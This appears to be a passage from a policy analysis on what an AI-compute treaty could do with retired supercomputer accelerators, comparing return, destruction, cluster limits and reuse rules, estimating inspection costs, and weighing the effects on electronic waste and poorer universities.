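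**Returning chips to the maker** would mean that fewer organizations held them. HPE supplied seven of the nine machines in the retirement schedule, and makers already keep records of serial numbers. But HPE says it remarkets most of what it takes back, so a return rule would have to specify which resales are allowed. Sending spares to another exempt laboratory would be harmless, but selling chips to an AI company would defeat the rule's purpose. In the United States, the rule would also conflict with the requirement that laboratories first offer surplus property to other federal agencies.

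Compulsory destruction is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can close the register once the chips are shredded. Its main weakness is the high price old chips could fetch under a strict cap. If Summit's V100s were worth close to $95 million, the laboratory or its supplier would have a strong reason to delay retirement, report false failures or lobby for exceptions. Inspectors would also have to count the chips while the machine was in service, since a check only at retirement would miss any sold earlier.

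**Limits on cluster size alone** would be the cheapest option. Regulators would ignore the chips' history and look for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. However, they would have to find small clusters, which Scher and colleagues consider the hardest part of their plan. A dealer could also divide Frontier into 3,760 lots that are each within the limit.

The limit also becomes less useful as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. To give the same protection, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and 0.6 (fewer than five V100s) after three. Their draft addresses this by banning research on more efficient training and on training spread over distant sites. Without those bans, a regime could not rely on a cluster limit for long.

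The Montreal Protocol suggests another approach, requiring exempt users to take used stock first. After the phase-out, countries could allow new CFCs for essential uses only if existing stocks of stored or recycled CFCs could not supply enough of adequate quality, according to UNEP's report of the 1992 meeting. Under a similar rule, a laboratory that wanted new exempt accelerators would have to show that retired ones could not meet its needs. That would keep old chips in scientific use and reduce the number of new exempt chips. But laboratories replace their machines largely because they want faster ones, so most could argue that old chips were not good enough.

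### What tracking would cost

The nine machines in the retirement schedule have about 216,000 accelerators. If inspectors checked each one at retirement, they would check about 31,000 a year over seven years. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per person per year, this would take 31 inspectors. If each cost $200,000 a year with travel and support, which is a guess, the total would be about $6 million a year, or $200 per chip. Shavit's rate includes time to examine logs and look for tampering, so inspectors who only read serial numbers could probably work faster.

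The $200 cost of tracking is reasonable for an A100 with an asking price of $6,200, but it is twice the price of a V100 that sells for $100. Without a cap, a regulator would have little reason to track V100s. Under a strict cap, the same chip might be worth $3,450, and tracking it would make more sense. A regime could track only chips that meet a minimum speed, but it would have to reconsider that minimum as prices and AI methods changed.

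Tracking chips after they leave the laboratory would cost more per chip, because small owners are scattered. An inspector can check hundreds of chips in one trip to a machine room, while ten chips at a small company may need a separate trip. This favours counting chips as they leave the laboratory, or limiting resale to owners who are already inspected.

### Electronic waste and poorer universities

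Destroying the chips would add little to global electronic waste. All of Titan's equipment weighed about 195 tonnes, while the world discards tens of millions of tonnes of electronics a year. A destruction rule could also apply only to the accelerators, leaving memory, ordinary processors and racks for reuse. This would not work well for Alps, JUPITER and El Capitan, whose chips combine an accelerator with an ordinary processor, because destroying those chips would leave the nodes with no processor to run them.

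The larger loss is usable computing power, because a cap would leave few new chips to replace the shredded ones.

Poorer universities would lose the most from a rule that required retired chips to be destroyed. The South African programme that reuses old American clusters typically gives a site 20 nodes. Twenty of Frontier's nodes would have about 31 H100-equivalents of computing power and eight times the memory that the draft treaty allows without monitoring. Three nodes would already exceed the memory limit. A university that accepted 20 nodes would also have to accept international inspections, and it might not have the staff to run the machine.

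Remote location checks would not solve this, because many of the programme's early clusters spent months in customs or sat idle. A regulator would get no response from such a cluster and could not tell it apart from a stolen one.

Lending the chips might work better than giving them away. The laboratory would keep ownership, stay responsible for the register and collect the chips when the university finished with them. TACC already lends some of its old hardware, though on loose terms. A regulator could require a yearly list of serial numbers, with photographs, and pay for a visit when the list didn't match the register. The borrower would probably need the lender's help with this, and the lender would need funds for staff and shipping the chips back.
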